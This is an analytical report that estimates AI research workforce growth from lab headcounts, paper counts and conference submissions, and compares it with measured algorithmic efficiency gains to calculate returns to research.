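Moves between the three largest laboratories cancel out when their headcounts are added together. If each grew steadily between the dates in the table, and DeepMind grew 1.4-fold a year, they had about 10,000 employees in March 2025 and about 16,000 a year later. That is about 1.6-fold growth, or a doubling every year and a half. DeepMind's headcount is the most doubtful, but halving it would only raise the combined growth to about 1.7-fold. Anthropic's 2.7-fold growth is a poor guide to the field because the company started small and hired some of its staff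 from rivals.

A doubling of staff every year and a half is within Todd's range of one to three years, but it is much slower than the threefold annual growth in algorithmic efficiency. Unless returns to research are well above 1, other inputs such as experiment compute must account for much of that growth.

Even 1.6 is probably too high for the research workforce as a whole. Some of the 6,000 extra employees came from universities, smaller AI companies and other parts of large technology firms, where they may already have been improving AI algorithms. Their moves could still speed up progress, since a frontier laboratory can give a researcher far more compute than a university can. But this gain can't continue for long, because each researcher can make that move only once.

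### Hiring in 2026

Anthropic's growth rate probably held steady. The prospectus suggests that its staff grew by a factor of about 2.7 a year both before and after September 2025. The rate for the first nine months of 2026 is less certain because counts for December 2025 differ. The annual growth factor was about 3.0 if Anthropic started the year with 2,300 employees, and about 2.1 if it started with 3,000.

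Revelio's counts also grew steadily, at least until spring 2026, rising by 28 per cent in the third quarter of 2025, 25 per cent in the fourth and 27 per cent in the first quarter of 2026. Sci-Tech Today uses the same data but describes growth as slowing to 13.4 per cent a year. That is an error, because the counts on the same page rise from 1,573 to 3,830 in the latest year, or by 143 per cent.

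The *Financial Times* reported in March, citing two unnamed people, that OpenAI wanted about 8,000 employees by the end of 2026. That faster pace would more than double its staff in a year. Reuters could not verify the report, according to Republic World's *OpenAI to Nearly Double Workforce To 8,000 By End-2026*. Many of the planned jobs were for specialists who help businesses use OpenAI's products, so research staff would not have to grow as fast to meet the target. FirstIn counted 749 openings at OpenAI in August, and Denain and Hutcheson's figures imply roughly 700 in March. The company's demand for staff therefore doesn't seem to have fallen, though openings don't measure how many people it hired.

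Headcount estimates that fill gaps by extending a trend can't be used to detect a slowdown in hiring. When Epoch AI calculates revenue per employee, for instance, it assumes that staff numbers have kept growing at the average rate of the previous six months. This is reasonable for its purpose, but the estimated headcount would keep growing even if hiring had stopped.

### Experience and skill

A headcount gives a new graduate and a leading scientist the same weight, so it doesn't show whether a laboratory has accepted weaker candidates to keep growing. It also doesn't show whether staff have become more experienced, as they seem to have at Anthropic. Junior employees fell from 21 to 14 per cent of its technical departments after early 2025, and from 27 to 9 per cent of technical hires. Experience is only a rough proxy for the ability to find better algorithms, which none of these records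 measures directly.

The fall in junior hiring was at least partly Anthropic's choice. In an April 2026 survey, about a third of its machine learning managers and a fifth of its software engineering managers said they were hiring less because of AI. Technical hiring still grew in absolute terms. If it starts to fall, headcount alone won't be enough to tell whether the company has run short of good candidates or needs fewer of them.

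## Publication records: what the growth in machine learning papers shows

Staff records cover only a handful of companies. Publication records also cover universities, government institutes and smaller firms, and they go back several decades. Depending on the dataset and the period, the number of AI papers has taken between one and eight years to double. These rates don't reliably measure growth in research effort, because researchers can write more papers about the same amount of work, and companies can leave additional research unpublished.

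### How fast the number of papers has grown

Todd's figure of one doubling about every two years matches a count of papers on arXiv, a website where researchers post their work before or instead of formal publication. *Predicting the Future of AI with AI* (Krenn, Buffoni and colleagues, 2022) counted the new papers each month in four arXiv categories: artificial intelligence, neural and evolutionary computing, and the two machine learning categories, under computer science and statistics. The monthly number doubled roughly every 23 months, or grew by about 44 per cent a year.

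Krenn and colleagues used 143,000 papers from 1992 to 2020 to predict which concepts AI researchers would combine next. They mentioned the growth rate to show why nobody could keep up with the literature, not to measure research effort. Some of the growth may come from researchers who used to publish only in journals starting to post to arXiv, which raises the count without adding research. The four categories also leave out arXiv's categories for language and computer vision, although authors can list a paper under several categories at once.

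Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field, has a much broader count, which uses software to pick out AI papers from a large database of scholarly work. The number of English-language AI publications rose from about 102,000 in 2013 to about 258,000 in 2024. Growth averaged 9 per cent a year over that period but was only 6.3 per cent in 2024. This count includes every branch of AI, from robotics to older rule-based systems. Only about 34,000 of the 2024 publications dealt with generative AI, the branch that includes language models, but that number was growing much faster than the total.

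Submissions to the leading machine learning conferences, NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, are probably closer to the research that improves frontier models. A forum thread, *ICML 2025 Review Results are Coming! Fair or a Total Disaster?* (2025), lists ICML's submission counts for most of the past decade. They rose from 1,037 in 2015 to 4,990 in 2020, doubling every 2.2 years, almost as fast as the arXiv papers. Growth then slowed to a doubling every 3.9 years, reaching 12,107 submissions in 2025, a figure that Paper Copilot's *ICML 2025 Venue Overview* confirms. Growth seems to have slowed at NeurIPS too, where submissions rose from 9,467 in 2020 to 21,575 in 2025, according to NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025).

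Then submissions jumped. ICML (2026) received 24,661, about twice as many as the year before, and ICLR (2026) received 19,525, up from 11,603.

| Series | Period | Growth per year | Time to double |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers in four arXiv categories | Up to the early 2020s | 44% | 1.9 years |
| All AI publications in English | 2013–2024 | 9% | 8 years |
| ICML submissions | 2015–2020 | 37% | 2.2 years |
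| ICML submissions | 2020–2025 | 19% | 3.9 years |
| NeurIPS submissions | 2020–2025 | 18% | 4.2 years |
| ICLR submissions | 2025–2026 | 68% | 1.3 years |
| ICML submissions | 2025–2026 | 104% | 1 year |

Between 2020 and 2025, submissions grew 2.3-fold at NeurIPS and 2.4-fold at ICML. At the rate of the arXiv trend, they would have grown about sixfold. A doubling every two years reasonably describes the growth of machine learning in the late 2010s, but submissions to the leading conferences grew more slowly than that in the first half of the 2020s and faster in 2026.

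The jump in 2026 covers a single year, and submissions are a loose measure of finished research. Authors withdrew about a quarter of ICLR's submissions before a decision. Each of the three conferences accepts about a quarter of the papers it receives. In its retrospective on the review process, ICLR (2026) hopes that reviews will help rejected authors improve their papers for future publication. Many presumably submit them to another conference, so adding the three conferences together would count some papers more than once. As rejected papers accumulate, resubmissions could also raise the count at every conference without any new research.

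### Papers and people

The number of researchers in a field equals the number of papers multiplied by the average number of authors per paper, divided by the average number of papers on which each researcher appears. If a field publishes 1,000 papers with three authors each, and every researcher appears on two of them, it has 1,500 researchers. If it later publishes 2,000 papers with four authors each, and every researcher appears on four, it has 2,000 researchers. The number of papers has doubled, but the workforce has grown by only a third.

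Attendance figures suggest that something similar has happened in machine learning. Between 2019 and 2026, ICML's submissions rose about sevenfold, while its attendance rose 3.5-fold, from 6,483 to about 22,800, even counting online participants. NeurIPS attendance grew from 1,354 in 2010 (NeurIPS, 2025) to about 26,400 in 2025 (Stanford HAI), an increase of 22 per cent a year, or a doubling every three and a half years.

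Attendance is an erratic measure, though. In 2026 it fell by 11 per cent at ICLR and almost tripled at ICML. Location, venue size and online access all affect it, and many attendees have not written a paper.

The number of reviewers has also grown more slowly than the number of papers. ICLR had 68 per cent more submissions in 2026 than in 2025, but only 18 per cent more reviewers. Su and Su write in *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for self-ranking in reviews* that ICML submissions have grown exponentially and the pool of good reviewers much more slowly. Some lag is natural because someone who has just written a first paper is not yet a good reviewer. If the number of authors had jumped in 2026, the reviewer pool might take a few years to catch up.

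Authors can also split one project into several papers. This is hard to measure because nobody can observe the single paper they might have written instead. Splitting raises the growth rate of paper counts only if it is becoming more common.

Some new authors already had research experience. NeurIPS's organisers report that people with backgrounds from statistical physics to psychology have joined the field. A physicist who moves into machine learning adds to the AI research workforce, but a psychologist who uses an existing model to analyse data adds to the paper count and probably does nothing to make models more efficient.

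### Research that companies do not publish

The research missing from publication records matters more than its volume suggests, because much of it is done at the companies with the most advanced models. Companies produced 87 of the notable AI models released in 2025 and universities produced one, but companies accounted for only about 11 per cent of AI publications with a known affiliation in 2024.

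The most-cited papers suggest that companies have become less open. Stanford HAI counts 19 company papers among the 100 most-cited AI publications of 2022 but only six among those of 2024. This probably exaggerates the change. Google alone contributed to seven of the 2024 papers, so the count of six must exclude at least some papers that companies wrote with universities. The list for a recent year can also change as citations accumulate.

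Companies are revealing less about how they build their models. Developers released 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 without their training code. In 2020, about as many notable models came with open training code as without it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also no longer disclose basic facts such as the amount of training data for several of their largest models.

If laboratories hire thousands of researchers and publish little of what they find, paper counts will understate the growth of research effort. The error is largest at the frontier laboratories, where Todd's argument most depends on a good measure. Unpublished research may also help explain why the staff of the three largest laboratories grew by about 60 per cent in a year, while submissions to NeurIPS and ICML had been growing by under 20 per cent a year. But the laboratories also hired people who were already doing AI research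 elsewhere.

### How much AI-written papers inflate the counts

AI systems can now draft a paper quickly, so some of the recent growth may not represent much human effort. ICLR found that many 2026 submissions cited publications that did not exist, a typical error of language models. Its organisers used software to flag suspicious references, and at least three people checked each flagged paper before it was rejected. ICLR rejected 779 submissions, or 4 per cent of the total, for breaking its rules, but this figure includes breaches other than false references and leaves out AI-written papers whose references were real.

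NeurIPS provides a more direct estimate. For its 2026 position papers, which argue for a view instead of reporting experiments, NeurIPS (2026) required authors to write most of the text themselves. After running an AI-text detector, it decided to ask for evidence of substantial human work on 123 submissions, or 12.7 per cent. The share could be much lower for ordinary research papers, because a set of experiments is harder to generate than an essay, or much higher, because the rule may have deterred some people from submitting AI-written essays.

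As a rough test, suppose that 12.7 per cent of ICML's 2026 submissions were written largely by AI and would not otherwise have existed. Without them, ICML would still have received about 21,500 submissions, 78 per cent more than in 2025. Submissions had grown by 28 per cent the year before. AI-written papers would have to make up about 37 per cent of the 2026 total to explain all of the growth beyond that rate. They can therefore explain some of the jump, but they can explain all of it only if they are about three times as common at ICML as among the position papers at NeurIPS.

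AI can also raise output without leaving much trace in the text. A researcher who uses AI to program experiments may finish three papers in the time two used to take, then write all three without AI. *An analysis of AI-generated content*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applied the NeurIPS detection method to another set of submissions. It found more AI-generated text than average in single-author papers and in papers by people who were first author on several, as we would expect if AI lets individuals write more papers. But the detector measures writing style, so it can't show how much of the research AI did.

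Acceptance rates don't show whether the additional papers were as good as the rest. ICML accepted about 27 per cent of submissions in both 2025 and 2026, which might mean that they were, or that reviewers tend to accept about the same share whatever they receive. At ICLR, the rate fell from 32 to 27 per cent.

AI-assisted papers make the human workforce appear to grow faster than it does. Paper counts that include them are less misleading as a measure of total research effort, which includes work by AI systems, but a paper that a model wrote in an hour still shouldn't count as much as one that took a team six months.

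### Longer reference lists and larger teams

The content of papers may be more informative than their number. If the burden of knowledge is rising, papers should have longer reference lists and more authors. In the Effective Altruism Forum post *Are New Ideas in AI Getting Harder to Find?*, Harrison (2024) looked for both trends in AI papers from 1983 to 2023.

Harrison started with about 328,000 results from Semantic Scholar, an online database of research papers. Publication standards differ between journals, so he kept only papers from 12 long-established journals and conferences, assuming each had fairly stable standards. That left 5,186 papers. He then added 1,422 arXiv papers from 2012 onwards that each had more than 15 citations.

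The average number of authors and references per paper rose in both groups, and rose faster among the arXiv papers. Harrison reports that the trends are statistically significant but gives no confidence intervals. Earlier studies by Brendel and Schweitzer found similar trends in mathematics and economics.

The sample represents modern machine learning poorly. It includes the general AI conferences AAAI and IJCAI, and journals such as *Robotica* and *Computer*, but leaves out NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. The arXiv papers are more relevant, but the citation threshold may distort their trend in team size. A paper from 2023 had much less time to collect 15 citations than one from 2013, so the recent papers in the sample were cited unusually quickly. If large teams attract citations faster, the average team would appear to grow even if teams across the field did not.

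Brendel and Schweitzer also restricted their analysis to authors' first publications, so that an ageing profession would not distort the results, and examined authors' ages and how specialised their work was. Harrison did none of this for AI, although he guessed, with about 80 per cent confidence, that the trends would remain among first-time authors.

Other explanations for Harrison's findings are at least as plausible. In a comment on his post, Aaron Scher suggested that graduate students now have to produce more papers, and that joining each other's projects is one way to do it. Expectations about how many references a paper needs may also have changed. Large AI experiments take a lot of engineering, which can require a bigger team even if each member could understand the whole project.

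Harrison conceded that he had worded his conclusion too strongly. He now treats the result as weak evidence for something he already believed, partly because inventors' teams have grown in patent records too, where academic customs can't be the cause. The study can provide little more than weak evidence, and it can't be used to estimate β, the exponent for rising difficulty in Jones's model, because an increase in references doesn't measure how much more work a discovery requires.

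### Whether large fields make slower progress

Even if every paper took the same effort, more papers might not bring proportionally more important ideas. In their 2021 paper *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, Johan Chu and James Evans analysed 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects. When a subject produced many papers a year, citations went disproportionately to papers that were already well known. The list of leading papers changed more slowly, and a new paper had less chance of joining it. Chu and Evans suggest that researchers faced with so many new papers have no time to consider unfamiliar ideas, so they rely on the papers that everyone knows.

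Krenn and colleagues noticed a similar concentration in AI. They linked two concepts whenever a paper mentioned both in its title or abstract, and over the years a small share of concepts accounted for more and more of the links. They suggest that AI researchers have concentrated on a few dominant methods, such as deep learning, but add that more consistent terminology could also explain the trend.

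If researchers crowd into the same topics, they are more likely to duplicate each other's work. But citations measure attention rather than progress. Thousands of researchers may cite the transformer paper every year because the design still works, while other improvements continue to reduce the compute a model needs. The transformer displaced an established method in 2017, when machine learning was already a large and fast-growing field.

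Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk made a broader claim in their 2023 paper *Papers and patents are becoming less disruptive over time*. They scored each paper by averaging values assigned to later papers that cite it or the works it cites. A later paper counts as plus one if it cites the original but none of those earlier works, because the original seems to have replaced them. It counts as minus one if it cites both, and zero if it cites only the earlier works. With six later papers of the first kind, two of the second and two of the third, the score is (6 − 2) / 10, or 0.4.

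Between 1945 and 2010, the average disruptiveness score of papers fell by more than 90 per cent in every broad area of science studied. But as the average fell, the number of highly disruptive papers stayed fairly constant and the number of other papers increased greatly.

Critics doubt that even the average fell so far. Holst and colleagues, in their 2024 paper *Dataset artefacts are the hidden drivers of the declining disruptiveness in science*, point to papers whose references are missing from the database. Any such paper gets the maximum score once it is cited, because the database can't show whether later papers also cite its references. Missing references are more common among older papers, and most of the decline disappears when the affected papers are excluded. Park, Leahey and Funk have replied that the decline remains after they adjust for the problem.

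Petersen and colleagues raised another objection the same year, in *The disruption index is biased by citation inflation*. As reference lists get longer, a later paper is more likely to cite both the original paper and the papers it built on, which lowers the original's score even if the research is just as new. If Harrison is right that reference lists in AI have grown, a falling score in the field would be weak evidence that good ideas were harder to find.

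### When paper counts can stand in for research effort

The number of papers grows at the same rate as research effort only if the average effort per paper, the share of work that researchers publish, and the share of papers about better algorithms all stay constant. Effort includes experiment compute, so a paper that needed ten thousand chips represents more effort than one that needed ten. The two shares can be high or low, since only a change in them would distort the growth rate.

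These conditions probably held better in the late 2010s than they have since, and small changes in them can greatly alter the estimate of workforce growth. If the number of papers grows by 19 per cent a year, as ICML submissions did between 2020 and 2025, and each researcher writes 5 per cent more papers every year, the workforce is growing by about 13 per cent a year. If researchers instead publish 10 per cent less of their work every year, the workforce is growing by about 32 per cent. Both changes have probably been happening, but nobody has measured either well enough to correct for it.

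There is also some confusion about whether a paper represents effort or a discovery. Scher expects that the number of papers has grown faster than the number of researchers, which would make it look as if ideas were getting easier to find, but only if each paper counts as a discovery. If each paper represents a fixed amount of work, faster growth in papers means more work is going into the same gains in algorithmic efficiency, and the estimated returns to research fall. Both readings are unreliable, but treating papers as discoveries is worse because it gives the transformer and a minor refinement of it the same weight.

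Counting the different people who publish on training methods each year would remove the effect of authors writing more papers. It would still miss researchers whose employers don't let them publish, and only the laboratories know how many there are.

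## Efficiency measurements: what added research effort has bought

Counts of staff and papers measure AI research effort but not its results. Researchers estimate the results by comparing old and new models to see how much compute the newer methods save. Most estimates of the efficiency gain in language model pre-training are between twofold and threefold a year. Estimates that also cover later stages of training go up to tenfold. Dividing the growth in efficiency by the growth in research effort gives *r*, the returns to research. The main estimates of *r* for AI and other software are between about 0.8 and 2. They depend heavily on how researchers measure effort, and some of the gain attributed to research may come from growing compute.

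### How researchers measure the gain

The simplest method is to pick a level of performance and see how much less compute later models need to reach it. Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown did this in 2020 for AlexNet, the leading image classifier of 2012. According to Ho and colleagues, the compute needed to match AlexNet had fallen 44-fold by 2019, or by a factor of about 1.7 a year.

The estimated rate of algorithmic progress in image classification depends on the accuracy level chosen. In *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022), Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu estimated how quickly the compute needed to reach a given accuracy halved. It halved every 7.7 months at 60 per cent accuracy, every 5.4 months at 84 per cent, and every three weeks at 88 per cent. The last figure would mean that efficiency rose more than 200,000-fold a year, which is obviously not a real rate of progress. The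 best models without extra training data had reached only about 87 per cent, so a threshold of 88 per cent presumably left very few models to compare.

Ho and colleagues avoid a single threshold by fitting one equation to many models. They collected results for 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 on standard collections of text. Each result gives the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next piece of text. In simplified form, the equation is

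loss = a / N^p + b / D^q

*N* is the effective number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and *D* is the effective amount of training data. "Effective" means the actual amount multiplied by a factor that grows every year. A 2020 model counts as larger than a 2015 model of the same size because its designers knew better methods. The fitting procedure finds the growth rates that best explain the losses, given each model's size, data and date.

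Training compute is roughly proportional to parameters times data, so efficiency gains in the two multiply. If effective parameters doubled every 12 months and effective data every 24 months, effective compute would double every 8 months.

The actual result was also that efficiency doubled about every 8 months, or a 2.8-fold gain per year, usually rounded to threefold. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the doubling time runs from 5 to 14 months, so the yearly gain could be from 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold. Over ten years, the low rate would compound to a gain of about 400-fold and the high rate to about 17 million-fold.

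Later estimates for the whole training process are higher. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Parker Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker that puts the gain at 3.5-fold a year, and a 2026 essay by Anson Ho of Epoch AI that puts it at tenfold. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) uses an estimate between these, with training efficiency doubling every four and a half months, or rising 6.3-fold a year.

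Much of the spread comes from what each estimate covers. Ho and colleagues measured only pre-training, so they missed the gains from teaching models to reason before they answer. Another Epoch AI estimate treats the switch to reasoning models as equivalent to a tenfold increase in pre-training compute, although these models cost much more to run. How much this gain adds to the yearly rate depends on how many years it is spread over. If pre-training efficiency triples every year and the two gains multiply, the total is about 9.5-fold a year when the tenfold gain is spread over two years, and about 4.7-fold when it is spread over five.

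The recent estimates also rest on weaker data. Cunningham and colleagues point out that compute figures for models released since 2024 are uncertain because the companies publish so little. An analyst who underestimates how much compute a new model used will attribute the gains from the missing compute to better algorithms.

### Whether progress has sped up or slowed down

Ho and colleagues' equation cannot be used to test whether the rate of improvement changed, because it assumes a constant rate. They compared about 90 versions of the equation by leaving out one model at a time and predicting its loss from the others. Some versions in which the benefit of extra compute differed between designs or changed over time predicted almost as well as the version they chose. The data were too noisy to settle whether progress had been a steady multiplier.

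The compute needed to reach a fixed target, matching GPT-2, fell by a factor of about 2.5 a year between 2019 and 2026, close to Ho and colleagues' rate for 2012 to 2023. These rates show no sign that pre-training research has slowed down or sped up. The higher estimates for the whole training process suggest that total progress has accelerated. But they include reinforcement learning and reasoning, which the older figures leave out, so comparing them exaggerates any acceleration.

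Jones's model predicts a steady rate of progress in a field whose workforce is growing steadily and whose discoveries are getting harder. We would also see a steady rate if progress depended mainly on compute, which has grown steadily too.

### Gains that grow with compute

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, which first appeared in November 2025, Gundlach and colleagues tried to find out which improvements had produced a 22,000-fold efficiency gain between 2012 and 2023. They took that total from Ho and colleagues' work.

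They began with ablation experiments, changing one component of a small transformer at a time and measuring how much compute it then needed to reach the same loss. The components included the activation function, the method of marking word order and the optimiser (the rule for adjusting parameters during training). Most of these improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two.

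All the tested changes together, including the switch from the LSTM to the transformer, made the small model 7.9 times as efficient. Multiplying the separate gains would have given a factor of 21.7, so the improvements partly overlap. This is another reason not to measure progress by counting published improvements.

Some changes, such as better training data, were too hard to test. Adding other researchers' estimates for these brings the total to about 76-fold, still nearly 300 times too small.

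To look for the rest, Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers with 1.6 million to 29 million parameters. The transformer's advantage grew with scale. It needed about an eighth of the LSTM's compute to reach an easy target and about a twenty-ninth to reach a harder one. Their fitted curves imply that every tenfold increase in compute roughly doubles the advantage. Extrapolating the curves to 2023 training budgets implies that switching from the LSTM to an early transformer reduces the compute needed by a factor of 352.

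The better rule for balancing model size against data adds a factor of 3.7 at that scale, and the other improvements counted together add 2.6, bringing the total gain to about 3,360-fold. The two improvements whose benefit grows with training compute account for 88 per cent of that gain on a logarithmic scale.

This changes what the efficiency measurements say about researchers. Developers adopted the transformer once, but they trained larger models every year, and the same design saved a larger multiple of compute each time. Measured efficiency could therefore rise without a new discovery. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with a deliberately extreme equation:

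C = min(A, T) · T

*C* is capability, *A* is the quality of the algorithms and *T* is training compute. Suppose that *A* is 100 and *T* is 10. Capability is 10 × 10, or 100, and the usual estimate of efficiency, capability divided by compute, is 10. If compute rises to 100 and the algorithms stay the same, capability rises to 10,000 and estimated efficiency to 100. An analyst would credit researchers with a tenfold improvement even though the algorithms had not changed. If researchers had instead improved *A* to 1,000 with compute still at 10, the analyst would have measured no progress.

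The measured rate also depends on which older method is used for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of transformers whose compute grows every year and which all use the same mixture-of-experts design, which activates only part of the model for each piece of text. Their efficiency rises by about 63 per cent a year relative to an LSTM, but stays constant at twice that of an ordinary transformer.

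In other fields, researchers can separate the effects of algorithms and hardware by running new software on old computers and old software on new ones. A 2020 study did this for programs that solve logic puzzles, using computers from about 1999 as the old hardware. The two combinations solved about the same number of problems, which suggests that better algorithms had helped as much as better machines. The same test would make AI research look much less impressive. At a budget of 10^16 calculations, a tiny training run by current standards, Gundlach and colleagues estimate that a decade of better algorithms may have improved efficiency only 20-fold, less than the 32-fold gain that Moore's law would give over the same period.

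### How far the scale result can be trusted

The largest uncertainty comes from extrapolating to the compute budgets of 2023, which were tens of thousands of times larger than the biggest runs in these experiments (three days on eight chips). The estimated total gain is 3,360-fold. With the measured small-scale results held fixed, changing the gap between the two scaling curves by a quarter in either direction lowers that to 485-fold or raises it to about 36,000-fold. Over eleven years, that is between 1.8-fold and 2.6-fold a year. The share of the two large improvements is less uncertain, since they still account for most of the measured gain.

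Researchers have also spent years tuning transformers and very little time working out how to train large LSTMs. Better tuning might narrow the gap.

The new and old totals are closer when expressed as yearly gains. A 3,360-fold gain over eleven years is about 2.1-fold a year, and a 22,000-fold gain is about 2.5-fold. In a separate note from 2025, Whitfill argued that Ho and colleagues' method overstates progress because compute and measured efficiency are correlated across models. He thought the correction might reduce the total by about a factor of ten, which would also leave a yearly gain of around twofold. The two arguments use different methods, so their agreement is some reason to think threefold is too high for pre-training.

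Data could account for part of what is missing. Gundlach and colleagues did no experiments on datasets and judged the published estimates too uncertain to include in their total. Beren Millidge argued in a 2025 essay that most algorithmic progress is progress in data, through better filtering before training and better material for the later stages of training. If he is right, researchers would be no less important, since improving data is also research, but studies of model design would miss much of their work.

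Cunningham and colleagues accept that the usual equation is wrong but offer another explanation for the pattern. Researchers may have found methods that work best at large scale because they expected compute to keep growing. If it had stopped growing, they would have had more reason to look for methods that save compute at a fixed scale. On this view, the small gains at small scale reflect where researchers were looking, so they don't measure what researchers could have found.

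This is plausible for the frontier laboratories. It is less convincing for the whole field, because university researchers with a few chips have always had reason to look for improvements that help small models. Thousands of them have published such improvements, and the ones that Gundlach and colleagues tested raised efficiency less than tenfold in total. Neither side has direct evidence of what researchers would discover if compute stayed flat.

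The result implies that if hiring slowed while training compute kept growing, some of the measured gain would continue, because existing methods would keep becoming more valuable. If compute growth slowed too, hiring more people might not make up for it.

### Estimates of the returns to research

In *Estimating Idea Production*, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) call dividing one growth rate by the other the "naive method" and recommend it only for rough estimates. The method can mislead if λ, the exponent on research effort in Jones's equation, is small, because earlier years with less research effort then still matter a lot.

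They also describe three more demanding methods. A linear regression estimates λ and β separately from year-to-year changes in efficiency and effort. Maximum likelihood does the same but explicitly models the randomness in research. A Bayesian version adds prior assumptions about plausible values, which helps when data are scarce. The equation has three unknowns, so finding them takes at least four measurements of efficiency, even without randomness.

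Chess software provides unusually good data because developers frequently updated Stockfish, an open-source chess program, between 2013 and 2024, and each version's efficiency can be expressed as the compute it saves at a given playing strength. Progress came mostly in small steps, with one large jump in 2020, when the developers added a neural network. Erdil and colleagues therefore use statistical models that allow for jumps, since a model of smooth progress could give biased results. They estimate that *r* for chess is about 0.83. With that return, tripling research effort every year would raise efficiency about 2.5-fold a year.

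The method often fails elsewhere. A useful measure of research effort should at least predict progress better than an equation in which effort has no effect, but Erdil and colleagues report that often no measure passes this test. Efficiency and effort both tend to rise smoothly, so a simple upward trend can fit the data about as well as an equation that includes effort, even if researchers do contribute to progress. So a precise-looking estimate of *r* from such data deserves little trust.

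Cunningham and colleagues cite two sources for a β above zero in software, this study and a 2025 report by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson for Forethought. They support the basic premise of Todd's argument better than they support any particular figure for the workforce growth it requires.

In 2025, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated *r* for three subfields of AI research, measuring effort by the number of different people who had published in each. Chan and colleagues report that Ho and Whitfill's central estimates run from 1.2 to 1.9, with 90 per cent intervals of 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and 1.1 to 3.2.

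Tripling efficiency every year would require the workforce to grow 2.5-fold a year if *r* is 1.2, and about 1.8-fold if *r* is 1.9. Across the three intervals, the required growth ranges from about 1.4-fold a year at the highest *r* to 18-fold at the lowest.

The individual exponents raise another doubt. Averaged across the three subfields, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01. A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress about 2.6 times as fast, whereas it would less than double the pace if researchers duplicated each other's work. This estimate also conflicts with a 2020 review by Tiago Sequeira and Pedro Neves of many such estimates, which found fairly strong diminishing returns to extra research effort. AI researchers may help each other unusually well, but more likely something else that speeds progress was growing along with their number.

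### The calculation that gives a return of one

Cunningham and colleagues use the naive method for their rough calibration, in which efficiency and research effort both triple every year:

r = ln 3 / ln 3 = 1

The numerator is Ho and colleagues' threefold gain. For effort, the calculation assumes that research staff and experiment compute each roughly triple every year. The staff figure is based on headcounts at frontier laboratories, which suggest two- to threefold growth, and the compute figure is based on the world's total stock of AI chips, which has grown about 3.3-fold a year.

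They would normally have to weight each input's growth by its share of spending. The weights don't matter if both inputs triple, but the three largest laboratories together increased their staff only about 1.6-fold in the year to March 2026. If people and compute each account for half of spending, effort grows about 2.2-fold a year and *r* rises to 1.4. If people account for a third, *r* is about 1.2.

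Weighting inputs by spending also assumes that laboratories divide their money efficiently, so that another dollar would bring the same benefit whether spent on people or chips. If they misjudge this, the weights reflect what the laboratories believe about the two inputs rather than how much each contributes.

The choice of efficiency estimate, the numerator, affects *r* more. With Gundlach and colleagues' 2.1-fold yearly gain, *r* falls to about 0.7. With Anson Ho's tenfold gain for the whole training process, it rises to 2.1. The data also cover different periods, since the threefold gain is an average for 2012 to 2023 and the staff figures start in 2022 or later. If research effort grew more slowly in the 2010s, as seems likely for the frontier laboratories' combined spending on compute and staff, the true *r* for the earlier period was higher than 1.

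The calculation also leaves out AI systems that do research, because nobody outside the laboratories knows what share of spending they account for. Leaving them out was reasonable up to 2023, but for 2026 it would understate the growth in research effort and overstate *r*.

### How the choice of input changes the answer

Suppose that efficiency triples every year. The naive method then gives a different *r* for every measure of effort:

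| Measure of effort | Growth per year | Implied *r* |
|---|---|---|
| Total research effort, if it triples | 3x | 1.0 |
| Anthropic's staff | 2.7x | 1.1 |
| Staff of the three largest laboratories | 1.6x | 2.3 |
| arXiv papers, doubling every two years | 1.41x | 3.2 |
| ICML submissions, 2020–2025 | 1.19x | 6.3 |
| All AI publications in English | 1.09x | 12.7 |

The efficiency gains are the same in every row, but *r* is higher for the slower-growing measures of research effort because they leave out more of what produced the gains, especially compute and unpublished research. An *r* of 3.2 therefore doesn't mean that AI research is three times as productive as an *r* of 1 would suggest.

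Forecasters can safely use each *r* with the measure it came from, but they can go wrong if they take *r* from one source and workforce growth from another. Suppose they expect laboratory staff to grow more slowly in the 2030s, doubling only every two years. With the *r* of 3.2 from paper counts, efficiency would still triple every year and the slowdown in hiring would seem not to matter, but the yearly gain would eventually fall to about 1.5-fold with the *r* of 1.1 from Anthropic's staff.

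None of the measures in the table is clearly right. Erdil and colleagues note that narrow measures grow much faster in a young field than broad ones because they start from a smaller base. For example, the number of people working on the leading chess programs is a narrow measure, while the number working on any game-playing software is a broad one. Laboratory staff is a narrow measure. Paper counts are broader and cover most of the same years as Ho and colleagues' data.

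The best input for estimating when the talent pool will run out would be the number of people working on algorithms worldwide, adjusted for skill, together with the compute they use. No public series comes close to measuring this. Until one does, an *r* between 1 and 2 is a reasonable working range for total effort, but that range depends at least as much on judgement about which inputs to count as on measurement.

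### Compute, outside researchers and delays

Compute can distort *r* in two ways. Training compute raises measured efficiency if the gains from algorithmic improvements grow with scale, as they did in Gundlach and colleagues' experiments. Compute used for experiments helps researchers make discoveries, so leaving it out credits researchers with its contribution.

The second problem could explain the strange λ of 1.40. Suppose that authors and experiment compute each have a true λ of 0.5, and that each year compute triples and the number of authors grows by 73 per cent. Compute then grows twice as fast as the number of authors on a logarithmic scale. A regression that includes only authors would estimate their λ as 0.5 + (2 × 0.5) = 1.5. If β is 1, the apparent *r* is also 1.5, and efficiency rises about 2.3-fold a year. If compute stopped growing while the number of authors kept growing at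 the same rate, the yearly gain would eventually fall to about 1.3-fold.

Chan and colleagues agree that this kind of confounding makes *r* look higher than it would be with fixed or slowly growing compute. They also list reasons why it might be too low, such as that most estimates omit progress outside pre-training and that a more capable model may be worth more to research than its efficiency suggests. The size of either error is unknown. Separating the effects of researchers and compute would require periods or companies in which the two grew at different rates, but for most of AI's recent history they have risen together.

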